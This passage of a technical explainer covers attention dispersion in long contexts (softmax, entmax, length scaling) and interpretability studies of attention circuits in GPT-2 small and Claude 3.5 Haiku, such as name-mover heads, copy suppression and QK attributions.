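| Ordinary softmax | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| Log-length scaling | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| Shortlist of 256 documents | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Separate retriever | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

With ordinary softmax, the right document's share of one late layer's attention output fell from 0.91 at 500 documents to 0.01 at 10,000. The output shrank by only about a third, but almost all of it now came from the wrong documents. Log-length scaling recovered much of the lost accuracy, although the right document still received only about 2% of that layer's attention. Adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, a change designed for attention sinks, barely helped.

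### Giving irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero

Softmax gives every token some weight, and dispersion comes from adding up thousands of these small amounts. An alternative called α-entmax cuts them off:

$$w_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula turns into softmax. For the earlier example scores of 2, 1 and 0, entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$ gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Adding a thousand more tokens with a score of 0 leaves these weights unchanged, while under softmax it lowers the top weight from 0.665 to 0.007.

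Entmax can still disperse if the number of tokens above the threshold grows along with the text. It can also become too narrow, because longer texts tend to contain more extreme scores. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combined it with length scaling. Their version, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by $\delta + \beta(\ln n)^{\gamma}$ before applying entmax, and each head can learn its own values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They compared several repairs on max retrieval, training on the same small sets as before:

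| Attention | 16 items | 1,024 items | 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 99.2% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| Softmax trained at a very low fixed temperature | 99.2% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Log-length scaling | 99.4% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 99.4% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 16$ | 99.6% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| ASEntmax, $\alpha = 1.5$, $\gamma = 3$ | 99.6% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

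Each row is the best of several training runs, so the results for all the methods look better than the ten-run averages above. A very low fixed temperature did almost as well as log-length scaling, so adjusting to the length added little here. Even the best method was wrong on more than a third of the largest sets, which would be expected if some of the errors come from ranking.

Exact zeros alone were not enough for language models to retrieve information reliably from texts longer than those they were trained on. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models of 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a hidden passkey in 16,000 tokens. Models using softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time, and those using plain entmax 1.2%. The success rate rose to 75.2% with log-length scaling and 97.4% with ASEntmax. On a harder version of the task at 8,000 tokens, even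 models using ASEntmax succeeded only 25.4% of the time.

Entmax is harder to compute efficiently than softmax, but *AdaSplash* (2025) provides software that makes training on long texts practical. In *EntmaxKV* (2026), entmax models retrieved passkeys perfectly from texts of up to about 200,000 tokens, roughly six times their training length, sometimes while reading less than 0.1% of the stored keys and values.

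### Can larger scores or more layers do the job?

A trained model may be able to counter this blurring by learning larger scores, because the gap it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, $n$. A token gets at least half the weight if its score exceeds every other score by $\ln(n-1)$, which is about 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. The scores in some Gemma heads already span a range that wide.

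It is hard to train a head to produce this lead. The output of a very sharp head barely responds to changes in its scores, so training on short texts does little to widen the gap. Bansal and colleagues planted a one-line bug in a code repository and varied how much of the surrounding code they gave a model, from 5 lines to 10,000. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters fell sharply as the code grew. Letting the models write out their reasoning first helped with short inputs but hardly at all with the longest ones. Each reasoning token had to retrieve the bug through the same attention heads, and could pass on no more of the bug's signal than its attention weight on the bug allowed.

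Bansal and colleagues then adjusted only the query matrices, with a few training steps on the input text. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average scores on two sets of long-text tasks by 12.6 and 14.1 points. The existing keys evidently allow better attention scores than the model normally computes, although the benchmark results do not show how much of the gain came from widening the top attention score's lead over the others.

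Broad attention can be appropriate. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) measured how many of the most-attended tokens a model must keep for its prediction error to stay within 5% of normal. When the context grew eightfold, this number grew by a factor of 4.1 to 6.6 across Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. That could reflect dispersion, but a longer text also contains more useful information.

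Veličković and colleagues' theorem covers every layer of a deep model, but only for heads that attend to the whole text. It therefore only partly answers the other objection, that a deep model can divide the search among its layers, with early heads finding the largest item in each part of the text and later heads selecting among those items. The theorem also does not establish which layer fails first. In a model without residual connections where all tokens can attend to one another, once every head in one layer disperses completely, all later layers do too. Residual connections, which most transformers have, prevent this because each token keeps its own vector.

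Depth alone did not prevent the failure in document search. The Qwen3 model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained has 28 layers and builds up its estimate of relevance over about ten of them, yet its performance still collapsed. Gemini-3-flash, a much larger commercial model not trained on the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on MS MARCO.

Dividing the work did succeed when an early stage could discard documents. In the shortlist method, layer 16 scores every document, and later layers attend only to the best 256, the same number as in training. The separate retriever ranks documents by similarity and applies no softmax across the collection. The shortlist method nearly matches it on HotpotQA, so dilution accounts for almost all of the original failure there. On MS MARCO, even the separate retriever drops to 20.2%, which suggests that most of the decline comes from documents that are hard to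 tell apart.

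## Choosing between names in GPT-2 small and between answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the max-finding model, a single head both scored the candidates and copied the winner. Larger models often split this work, so that some heads change the scores other heads use. The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They tested 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The model preferred the right name to the other name 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. A gap of 3.56 makes the right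 name about 35 times as likely as the other.

### From the second "John" to "Mary"

A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do something close to this. They label each head by its layer and number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

The process starts at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write information about where it is. Other heads provide the same information by a longer route. Previous-token heads copy "John" into the residual stream of the next word, "went", and induction heads then attend from the second "John" to "went". (Induction heads attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, usually in order to copy it. Here the model uses their output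 to locate the first "John".)

The next step happens at the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy the information stored there. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

In the last step, three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the name they attend to. They also attend from "to", so their queries include what the S-inhibition heads have written. Their average weight on the right name is 0.59. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of individual names through each head's OV circuit. The same name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

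### Lowering John's score raises Mary's weight

An S-inhibition head adds a vector to the residual stream at "to", which changes a name mover's query by some amount $\Delta q$. The score of each source token $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta s_j = \frac{\Delta q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If John's key points opposite to $\Delta q$ and Mary's key is at right angles to it, John's score falls and Mary's doesn't change.

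Suppose a name mover starts with a score of 4 for each name and 3 for "When", the first word. In many models, a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token would take the place of "When". Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that GPT-2 does not use one. Its heads normally put their weight on the first word when they have nothing to add to the output. The table leaves out all the other words.

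| Scores of Mary, John, "When" | Weight on Mary | Weight on John | Weight on "When" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 4, 1, 3 (John lowered by 3) | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 7, 4, 3 (Mary raised by 3) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Lowering John's score by 3 raises Mary's weight from 0.42 to 0.71, even though Mary's score stays the same. The weight on "When" grows by the same factor, about 1.67, because the ratio of two weights depends only on their scores. If the head adds 10 to a name's logit per unit of weight on that name, it goes from adding equally to both names' logits to adding about 6.7 more to the logit for "Mary".

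An analyst who froze the pattern in the second row would see the head copying "Mary" with a weight of 0.71, and could not tell that an S-inhibition head was responsible. That head wrote at "to", while the name mover's output comes from the values at "Mary", "John" and "When". With the weights fixed, no path leads from the S-inhibition head through the name mover to the logits. (A real name mover can also attend to "to" itself, which would leave a weak path.)

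The last row shows another way to favour Mary. Raising Mary's score by 3 gives the same ratio between the two names as lowering John's by 3, but it takes weight away from "When" instead of adding to it. We can't tell these two changes apart by comparing only the names.

### Reversing the signal reverses the answer

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the second run, but only along a chosen path, such as the one into the name movers' queries. If the model's output then favored the right name less strongly, that path mattered.

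This is how they identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The only heads with a large direct effect on the two names' logits were in the last three layers, after the S-inhibition heads.

They then separated two kinds of information in the S-inhibition heads' output: which name occurs twice, and where its first occurrence is. They took the output from altered sentences, inserted it into the run on the original sentence, and recomputed everything after it. The table gives the average lead of the right name, in logits:

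| Information about which name is repeated | Original position | Position of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing both kinds of information turned a lead of 3.55 for the right name into a lead of 3.16 for the wrong one. The name movers now attended to the first "John" and copied it. Position mattered more than identity, since reversing it alone made the model prefer the wrong name on average. The right name's lead is roughly the sum of the two effects, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity, each counted as positive if the information indicates the right name and negative if it indicates the wrong one. This sum predicts the six results with an average error of 7% of the original lead.

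The position appears to be relative, since sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John" gave an almost identical result. The information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, consistent with the circuit. Patching these heads with altered positions had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing only the identity of the repeated name had less than 8%.

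If the model works by rejecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John, the wrong name, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They noted that anyone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the circuit behaves on these sentences.

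The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. The list of parts is therefore incomplete, although the account of the main route is well supported.

### A pointer to the first or second name

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) later examined the signal that passes from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. They split each S-inhibition head's OV circuit into 64 components, each of which can write in only one direction, and calculated from the parameters how strongly each component feeds into the QK circuit of name mover 9.9. One or two components dominated in each head. The strongest component of head 8.6 was five standard deviations above that head's average.

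To test whether these components mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured head 9.9's attention weight on the right name minus its weight on the first mention of the wrong one. Removing a single head's strongest component generally cut this difference by 7 to 14%, but removing head 7.3's had little effect.

They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's direction. The replacement came from the model's parameters, so it contained no information about the sentence. A large multiple in one direction made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and one in the opposite direction made it avoid the second, whichever name was the right answer. The signal therefore identifies a name by its place in the order, and the name mover can use it only if its keys record which name came first.

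To check that the pointer affects the answer as well as the attention weights, Merullo and colleagues swapped these components' signals between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the average difference between the two names' logits and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this task removed 111.5% and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases. A few directions found from the parameters alone therefore carry most of the signal.

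The same heads are active in ordinary text, particularly in comma-separated lists, where the model should avoid repeating items. Merullo and colleagues built a harder test in which a prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. They set three inhibition components to values that depended on the right answer's position in the first list. This raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scored with four. Because the intervention used the right answer's position, these results show how well the pointer can indicate a position, not how well the model could use it unaided. With around ten objects or more, the settings for different positions began to fragment, and the pointer singled out one object less reliably.

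Franco and Crovella approached the same connection from the receiving side by splitting a head's attention score into 64 terms, one for each component of its QK circuit. Usually only a few terms mattered. S-inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six when it attended strongly to a token. They also measured the part of each source token's vector that gives it a high score in name mover 9.9, and found that this part cleanly separates names from other words. This fits the worked example, in which both names start with high scores and the inhibition signal determines which one is selected.

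They then altered the signals passing between pairs of heads. Each change was small, and the residual stream vectors before and after it generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 means an identical direction. Even so, removing a signal almost always reduced the preference for the right name, and strengthening it increased the preference. For comparison, they added similar changes in randomly chosen directions.

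The name "inhibition" may describe only part of what these heads do. Franco and colleagues used the 2026 method that recomputes the softmax as it removes contributions, and found that GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. Head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the features at the two tokens match. A match with Kelly's key would raise Kelly's score, as in the last row of the worked example, although Franco and colleagues describe this as suppressing "Jack". When the subject comes second, the match relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model produced these descriptions by summarizing examples, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive.

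Earlier measurements do not settle how much of the effect comes from lowering one score and how much from raising the other. Wang and colleagues compared the weights on the two names, and Merullo and colleagues subtracted one weight from the other. Tracking the weight on a third token, such as the first word, would help separate the two contributions.

### Suppressing a token by writing against it

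GPT-2 small also has heads that suppress a name directly. Wang and colleagues found two, 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to names much as name movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. They called these heads negative name movers and speculated that they limit the loss from confident mistakes.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head 10.7 does this in ordinary text too. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends from "and" to "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

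Both halves of this behaviour are visible in the head's parameters. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most. For 95.7%, a query that represents a prediction of the token gives that token the highest score. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything except this mechanism from the head's output, 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

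A calculation that freezes the attention pattern reveals only one of the two kinds of suppression. Suppose head 10.7 has a weight of 0.5 on "John" and subtracts 10 from John's logit per unit of weight. The frozen calculation correctly gives "John" a contribution of −5 through this head. When an S-inhibition head diverts the name mover's attention from "John", John's contribution through the name mover is a small positive number, and the frozen calculation doesn't show that it would otherwise have been larger.

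Freezing the attention patterns still doesn't show why 10.7 attends to "John". Its query depends on what the model currently predicts, so it suppresses a prediction less when that prediction is weaker. This helps explain why disabling all three name movers, surprisingly, reduced the preference for the right name by only 5%. Some later heads took over the copying, and the negative heads opposed it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. If the patterns were frozen, those heads would keep suppressing the name even after the prediction was gone.

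### Attribution graphs without a reason for attention

Similar gaps appear in analyses of much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced a particular output. Each node is a feature, a learned direction in the model's internal activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. To make the contributions additive, the team replaced the MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and froze the attention patterns.

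Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly shows that the model answered B because it attended to B, but not why it attended to B. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

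Kamath and colleagues filled part of the gap with QK attributions. The method first writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features. If the destination token has features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $f_i$, and the source token has features with strengths $b_j$ and directions $g_j$, the attention score is

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left( f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j \right)$$

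where $W_{QK}$ is the QK circuit written as a single matrix. The expansion is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the destination's features when the source's are fixed, and the other way round. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each end. A constant term and whatever the features fail to capture enter the sums in the same way. With a hundred active features at each end, a single score has 10,000 terms, so an analyst sorts them by size and reads the largest.

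A second calculation, called head loading, divides each edge of the graph among the attention heads that carry it, so the analyst knows which heads' scores to expand.

For a prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", two feature matches raise the score of "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the destination matches a feature for "the token after Mary" at the source, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The cross terms between the two matches are small, so each adds to the score almost independently.

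To test the "Aunt Sally" explanation, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where the relevant heads computed their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that unaltered heads normally shift their attention to compensate.

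### Moving the correct answer

The multiple-choice prompt asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. A small set of heads carries information about option B to the end of the prompt. Their scores come largely from "correct answer" features around 1945, which match both a constant term at the destination and features there that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. These heads therefore favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the prompt requires one.

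Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the "correct answer" features in the keys. They weakened these features on option B alone, then on B while strengthening them on A, and finally on B while strengthening them on C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism. Weakening B alone resembles what happens when the name-choice circuit lowers John's score. The intervention doesn't change the features on A or C, but both options gain weight because B loses some.

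The experiment shows how the model uses the "correct answer" features but not how it computes them. The graph suggests that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combine to produce them, but it doesn't show the rest of the computation because the features could not reconstruct all of the model's activity.

These heads do more than answer multiple-choice questions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of them on a broad sample of text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples with the strongest attention. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The features that mark relevance in these settings are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is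 probably one general behaviour, though they have checked only a handful of examples.

### Is a banana yellow or red?

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt says red. Kamath and colleagues expected it to recall the color of a banana and then compare it with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

The two answers depend on different heads, which carry information from "banana" to the position of the color word. In the yellow prompt, the information passes through what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and activates a feature for plausible properties of things. In the red prompt, it passes through discordance heads and activates a feature for statements that don't fit together. The features at "banana" are not clearly different in the two prompts, so they cannot explain the answers on their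 own.

The attention scores explain how concordance and discordance heads differ. A yellow feature at the destination and a banana feature at the source raise the score in concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads. Replacing yellow with red reverses both effects. This preference is partly visible in the parameters, since the QK circuits tend to give pairs of similar features positive scores in concordance heads and negative scores in discordance heads.

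Softmax turns these scores into something close to a yes-or-no test, because "banana" competes with every other token for the head's attention. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponentials of the other tokens' scores add up to $e^4$. If a match gives "banana" a score of 6, it gets 0.88 of the weight, and if a mismatch gives it a score of 2, it gets 0.12. The head's output therefore signals a match when most of the weight is on "banana", and otherwise comes mostly from other tokens.

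Kamath and colleagues weakened the yellow feature and strengthened the red feature in the queries of these heads, without changing the word "yellow" in the prompt. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even a single concordance or discordance head could change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

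The same heads respond to arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", the model outputs "Yes", and the concordance heads attend from 23 to the 5. Given "18+6=23?", it outputs "No", and the discordance heads attend more strongly. The matching feature at 23 represents numbers separated by intervals of 5, so the model seems to check a property of the sum without first computing the answer.

### Explaining the competition as well as the scores

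QK attributions explain attention scores, but Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the attention pattern also depends on competition between positions. In the name-choice example, the terms that raised Mary's weight appear only in the expansion of John's score. The method can expand every token's score, including the negative terms, but in 2025 an analyst still had to find the important terms by hand.

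Some 2026 methods include the competition in the calculation, as Franco and colleagues do. On sentences from the name-choice task, they could give a reliable short description of 63% of the resulting signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Their method can identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but does not trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses a measure that requires less computation. Its method, UNPACK, calculates how much each earlier component adds to the score of every source token, then takes the standard deviation of those amounts. A component that raises all the scores equally correctly gets zero. In GPT-2 small, UNPACK recovered the three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described, and identified whether each ran through queries, keys or values. It also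 gave the second mention of the repeated name much less credit than the first, a pattern that held in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

However, the standard deviation ignores each token's attention weight. A component that adds 3 to one token's score and subtracts 3 from another's gets a high value even if both tokens receive almost no attention before and after. UNPACK therefore reflects that only differences between scores matter, but not which of those differences affect the output.

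Other methods still break down only the scores, without calculating how much each part changes the weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't, which cancels whatever the two sets share. Lee and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that list which object is in which box. Some heads combined two kinds of match, one based on the order of the pairs and one on the object itself. When the researchers exchanged both parts between the keys of two boxes, most of the attention moved from the right box to the wrong one. Their breakdown also revealed partial matches with wrong boxes, which are easy to miss after softmax has reduced those boxes' weights.

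*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the parameter matrices into small parts and finds a related limit on what a query can explain. One query part responds strongly to forms of the verb "to be", but it has no important effect at some of these words. It influences attention only when a matching key part is also strongly active earlier in the text.

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose behaviour becomes clear only when the candidates are compared. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. After subtracting what all countries or cities have in common, the country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is almost unrelated to the keys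 of foreign ones (0.01). The foreign city therefore seems to get the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the others, much as "Mary" does when a name mover gives "John" a low score. This explains only part of what the head does in ordinary text.

Competition could also let a head attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by scoring the first kind higher. GPT-2 small has heads that use this kind of competition to respond to missing words. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads use such rules. They have so far studied only one pair of tokens at a time, and they say they could not detect such rules this way.

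## Rules about missing words and word counts in GPT-2 small's first layer

One feature in GPT-2 small's first layer responds to the end of a web address. It activates on the "com" of "http://video.cnbc.com" but not on the "com" of "http://twitter.com", because "twitter" draws the head's attention away from "://". Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found this exception while rewriting attention heads as rules about words.

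In the same month, Gibson's *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about some of the same heads. Their softmax denominators vary so little between ordinary texts that an analyst can treat them as constants. Under that approximation, no word affects the influence of any other.

### From a head's parameters to pairs of words

Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a vector of model activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They trained one with 2,048 features on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. For the residual stream, which is the heads' input, they used an existing set of 24,576 features.

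Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues instead calculated which input features turn each output feature on, using two numbers:

$$\text{value}(k) = u^{\top} W_V\, d_k, \qquad \text{match}(q,k) = d_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_k$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the output feature, $d_k$ is a feature at the source token and $d_q$ is a feature at the destination. The value score measures how much $k$ promotes the output feature once the head attends to it. The match score is the amount that $d_q$ and $d_k$ together add to the attention score.

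There are about 600 million possible pairs of source and destination features. For each output feature, the method keeps the 100 source features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 destination features that match it best. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on sample texts how much the output feature responds to a small change in each match.

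In the first layer, most input features correspond to particular words, so the pairs are easy to read. Friedman and colleagues illustrate three types of rule with an invented feature that promotes the word "English":

- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one word appears earlier and another is the current word, such as "Vancouver" followed later by "speak".
- An absence rule blocks the feature if a distracting word, such as "Montreal", also appears.
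- A counting rule requires a word to appear more than a certain number of times, or more often than another word. Here, the other Canadian cities might have to outnumber mentions of "Montreal".

Some real features need only one pair of words to activate. One in head 0 activates on "then" after an earlier "If". Another in the same head activates on many different pairs of car-related words, including "vehicle" followed by "cruise" and "truck" followed by "seat".

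### How one denominator produces all three rules

In the web-address feature, "://" has a value score of 0.119 and "twitter" has a score of −0.007, so "twitter" subtracts almost nothing directly. But "twitter" matches "com" more strongly than "://" does (0.097 versus 0.079), so it can receive a large share of the attention.

The match scores alone do not determine the attention weights, which also depend on how active each feature is. For illustration, suppose the exponentiated scores are 10 for each "://", 20 for each "twitter" and 10 for all the other words together, and that the other words have a value of zero. With $a$ copies of "://" and $b$ copies of "twitter", the head's output along the feature's direction is

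$$\frac{10a \times 0.119 - 20b \times 0.007}{10a + 20b + 10}$$

If the feature activates only when this exceeds 0.04, the results are:

| Copies of "://" | Copies of "twitter" | Total weight on "://" | Output | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.060 | On |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.026 | Off |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.045 | On |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.030 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.041 | On |

The first row follows a skip-gram rule, and the second adds an absence rule. The remaining rows look like a counting rule, since "://" has to outnumber "twitter". The same head can also require a minimum count without any distracting word. If the other words' exponentials added up to 30 instead of 10, one "://" would give an output of 0.030 and two would give 0.048, so the feature would need two copies. (Small models trained to count can use a similar competition with a fixed token.)

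In the second row, "twitter" gets half the attention. With the attention pattern held fixed, it contributes −0.0035 to the output. Removing "twitter" and letting the head recompute its attention would raise the output by 0.033, nearly ten times as much. Here the distracting word draws attention away from other words through its own key, whereas GPT-2's name movers attend less to a rival name because an earlier head changes their query.

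### How much of GPT-2 the rules describe

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features from each head. They predicted that a feature would be active whenever a text contained any of its listed pairs, then compared these predictions with the real activations. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The predictions were worse in higher layers, where features needed more rules.

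This test gives little information about absence rules. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most, and the negative examples were random texts that did not activate it. A random text is unlikely to contain "://", "com" and "twitter" together, so a rule that ignores "twitter" scores almost as well as one that accounts for it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours finding active cases over ruling out inactive ones.

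They searched for absence rules separately. For each feature, they took the strongest pair and looked for a distractor, another source feature that matched the destination even better but had a negative value score. In one place they report a distractor for over a quarter of first-layer features, and in another for over a third. Across all layers, they report one for a majority of features. Between 5 and 25% of texts containing a feature's strongest pair also contained its distractor, and activations were lower in those texts.

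An experiment tested whether the distractor was responsible by adding it to the start of texts that already contained the right pair. The average activation in first-layer heads fell, and it fell further with more copies.

The search gives a rough count of absence rules. It misses neutral distractors, which suppress a feature only by drawing attention away from other words. It also checks only one pair per feature, and some of the distractors it finds may rarely appear with that pair.

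The evidence for counting rules is limited to a few examples. One feature in head 10 responds more strongly to "games" when the word has appeared several times. In the published examples, its activation is 0.79 in the text with four uses of "games", 0.63 in the text with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 in the two texts with two. These values suggest that the response grows gradually with the count, but four texts of different lengths, chosen for their high activations, cannot establish a threshold.

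The method also assumes that the same feature attracts attention and supplies the value. This fails for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position, but whose output depends on whether that token is an adjective. In later layers, the rules must also describe what earlier layers computed, and Friedman and colleagues have no exact way to do this for MLPs.

### Heads with a nearly constant denominator

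Gibson began by splitting each exponentiated score into two factors. One, $p_i$, depends on the source token's position, and the other, $c(x_i)$, depends on which token it is. Both can also depend on the destination token. If the positional factors are scaled to sum to one, the attention weight is

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{\sum_j p_j\, c(x_j)}$$

The positional factors are the weights the head would give if every source token were the same. The denominator is then an average of the content factors, weighted by the positional factors.

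GPT-2's rescaling step mixes position and content before the head computes its keys, so the split is approximate. Gibson compared the approximate weights with the true ones on 100 texts and found that about 5% of the attention typically moved to different positions.

An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, the variance of the denominator is approximately

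$$\left(\sum_i p_i^2\right)\operatorname{Var}(c)$$

The first factor is small when the head spreads its attention over many positions, and the second is small when the head responds similarly to different words. The denominator is most likely to be stable when both hold. Suppose the content factors have a standard deviation equal to half their mean. The denominator then typically varies by 5% if the head spreads its positional weight evenly over 100 tokens, and by 25% if it spreads it evenly over only four.

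Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators directly. Six of the first layer's 12 heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have broad positional weights that decay slowly with distance. Gibson placed the word "the" at the destination in 1,000 texts and found that each of these heads' denominators tended to cluster around a common value, though some clusters were much tighter than others.

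The denominators in heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most because these heads respond differently to common function words, such as "the" and "of", whose frequency differs between texts. Programming texts gave unusual denominators in heads 6 and 8. In head 2, the denominator for a Java program was fairly steady, but at a different level than for ordinary prose.

### Finding neurons that recognize a topic

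If the denominator is a constant $D$, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{c(x_i)\,v(x_i)}{D}$$

where $v(x_i)$ is the token's value. The fraction depends only on the token, so the head adds a fixed vector for each word, scaled by its position. This is less restrictive than a frozen attention pattern. Replacing a word still changes the weight at that position, but it no longer changes the weights of the other words.

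The six heads have similar positional weights, so Gibson combined them into one weighted sum. Gibson could then calculate how much each word in the vocabulary raises or lowers the input to any of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP. This requires typical values for the denominators, which can't be calculated from the parameters alone. Gibson obtained them by running the model on one calibration text with an average share of function words.

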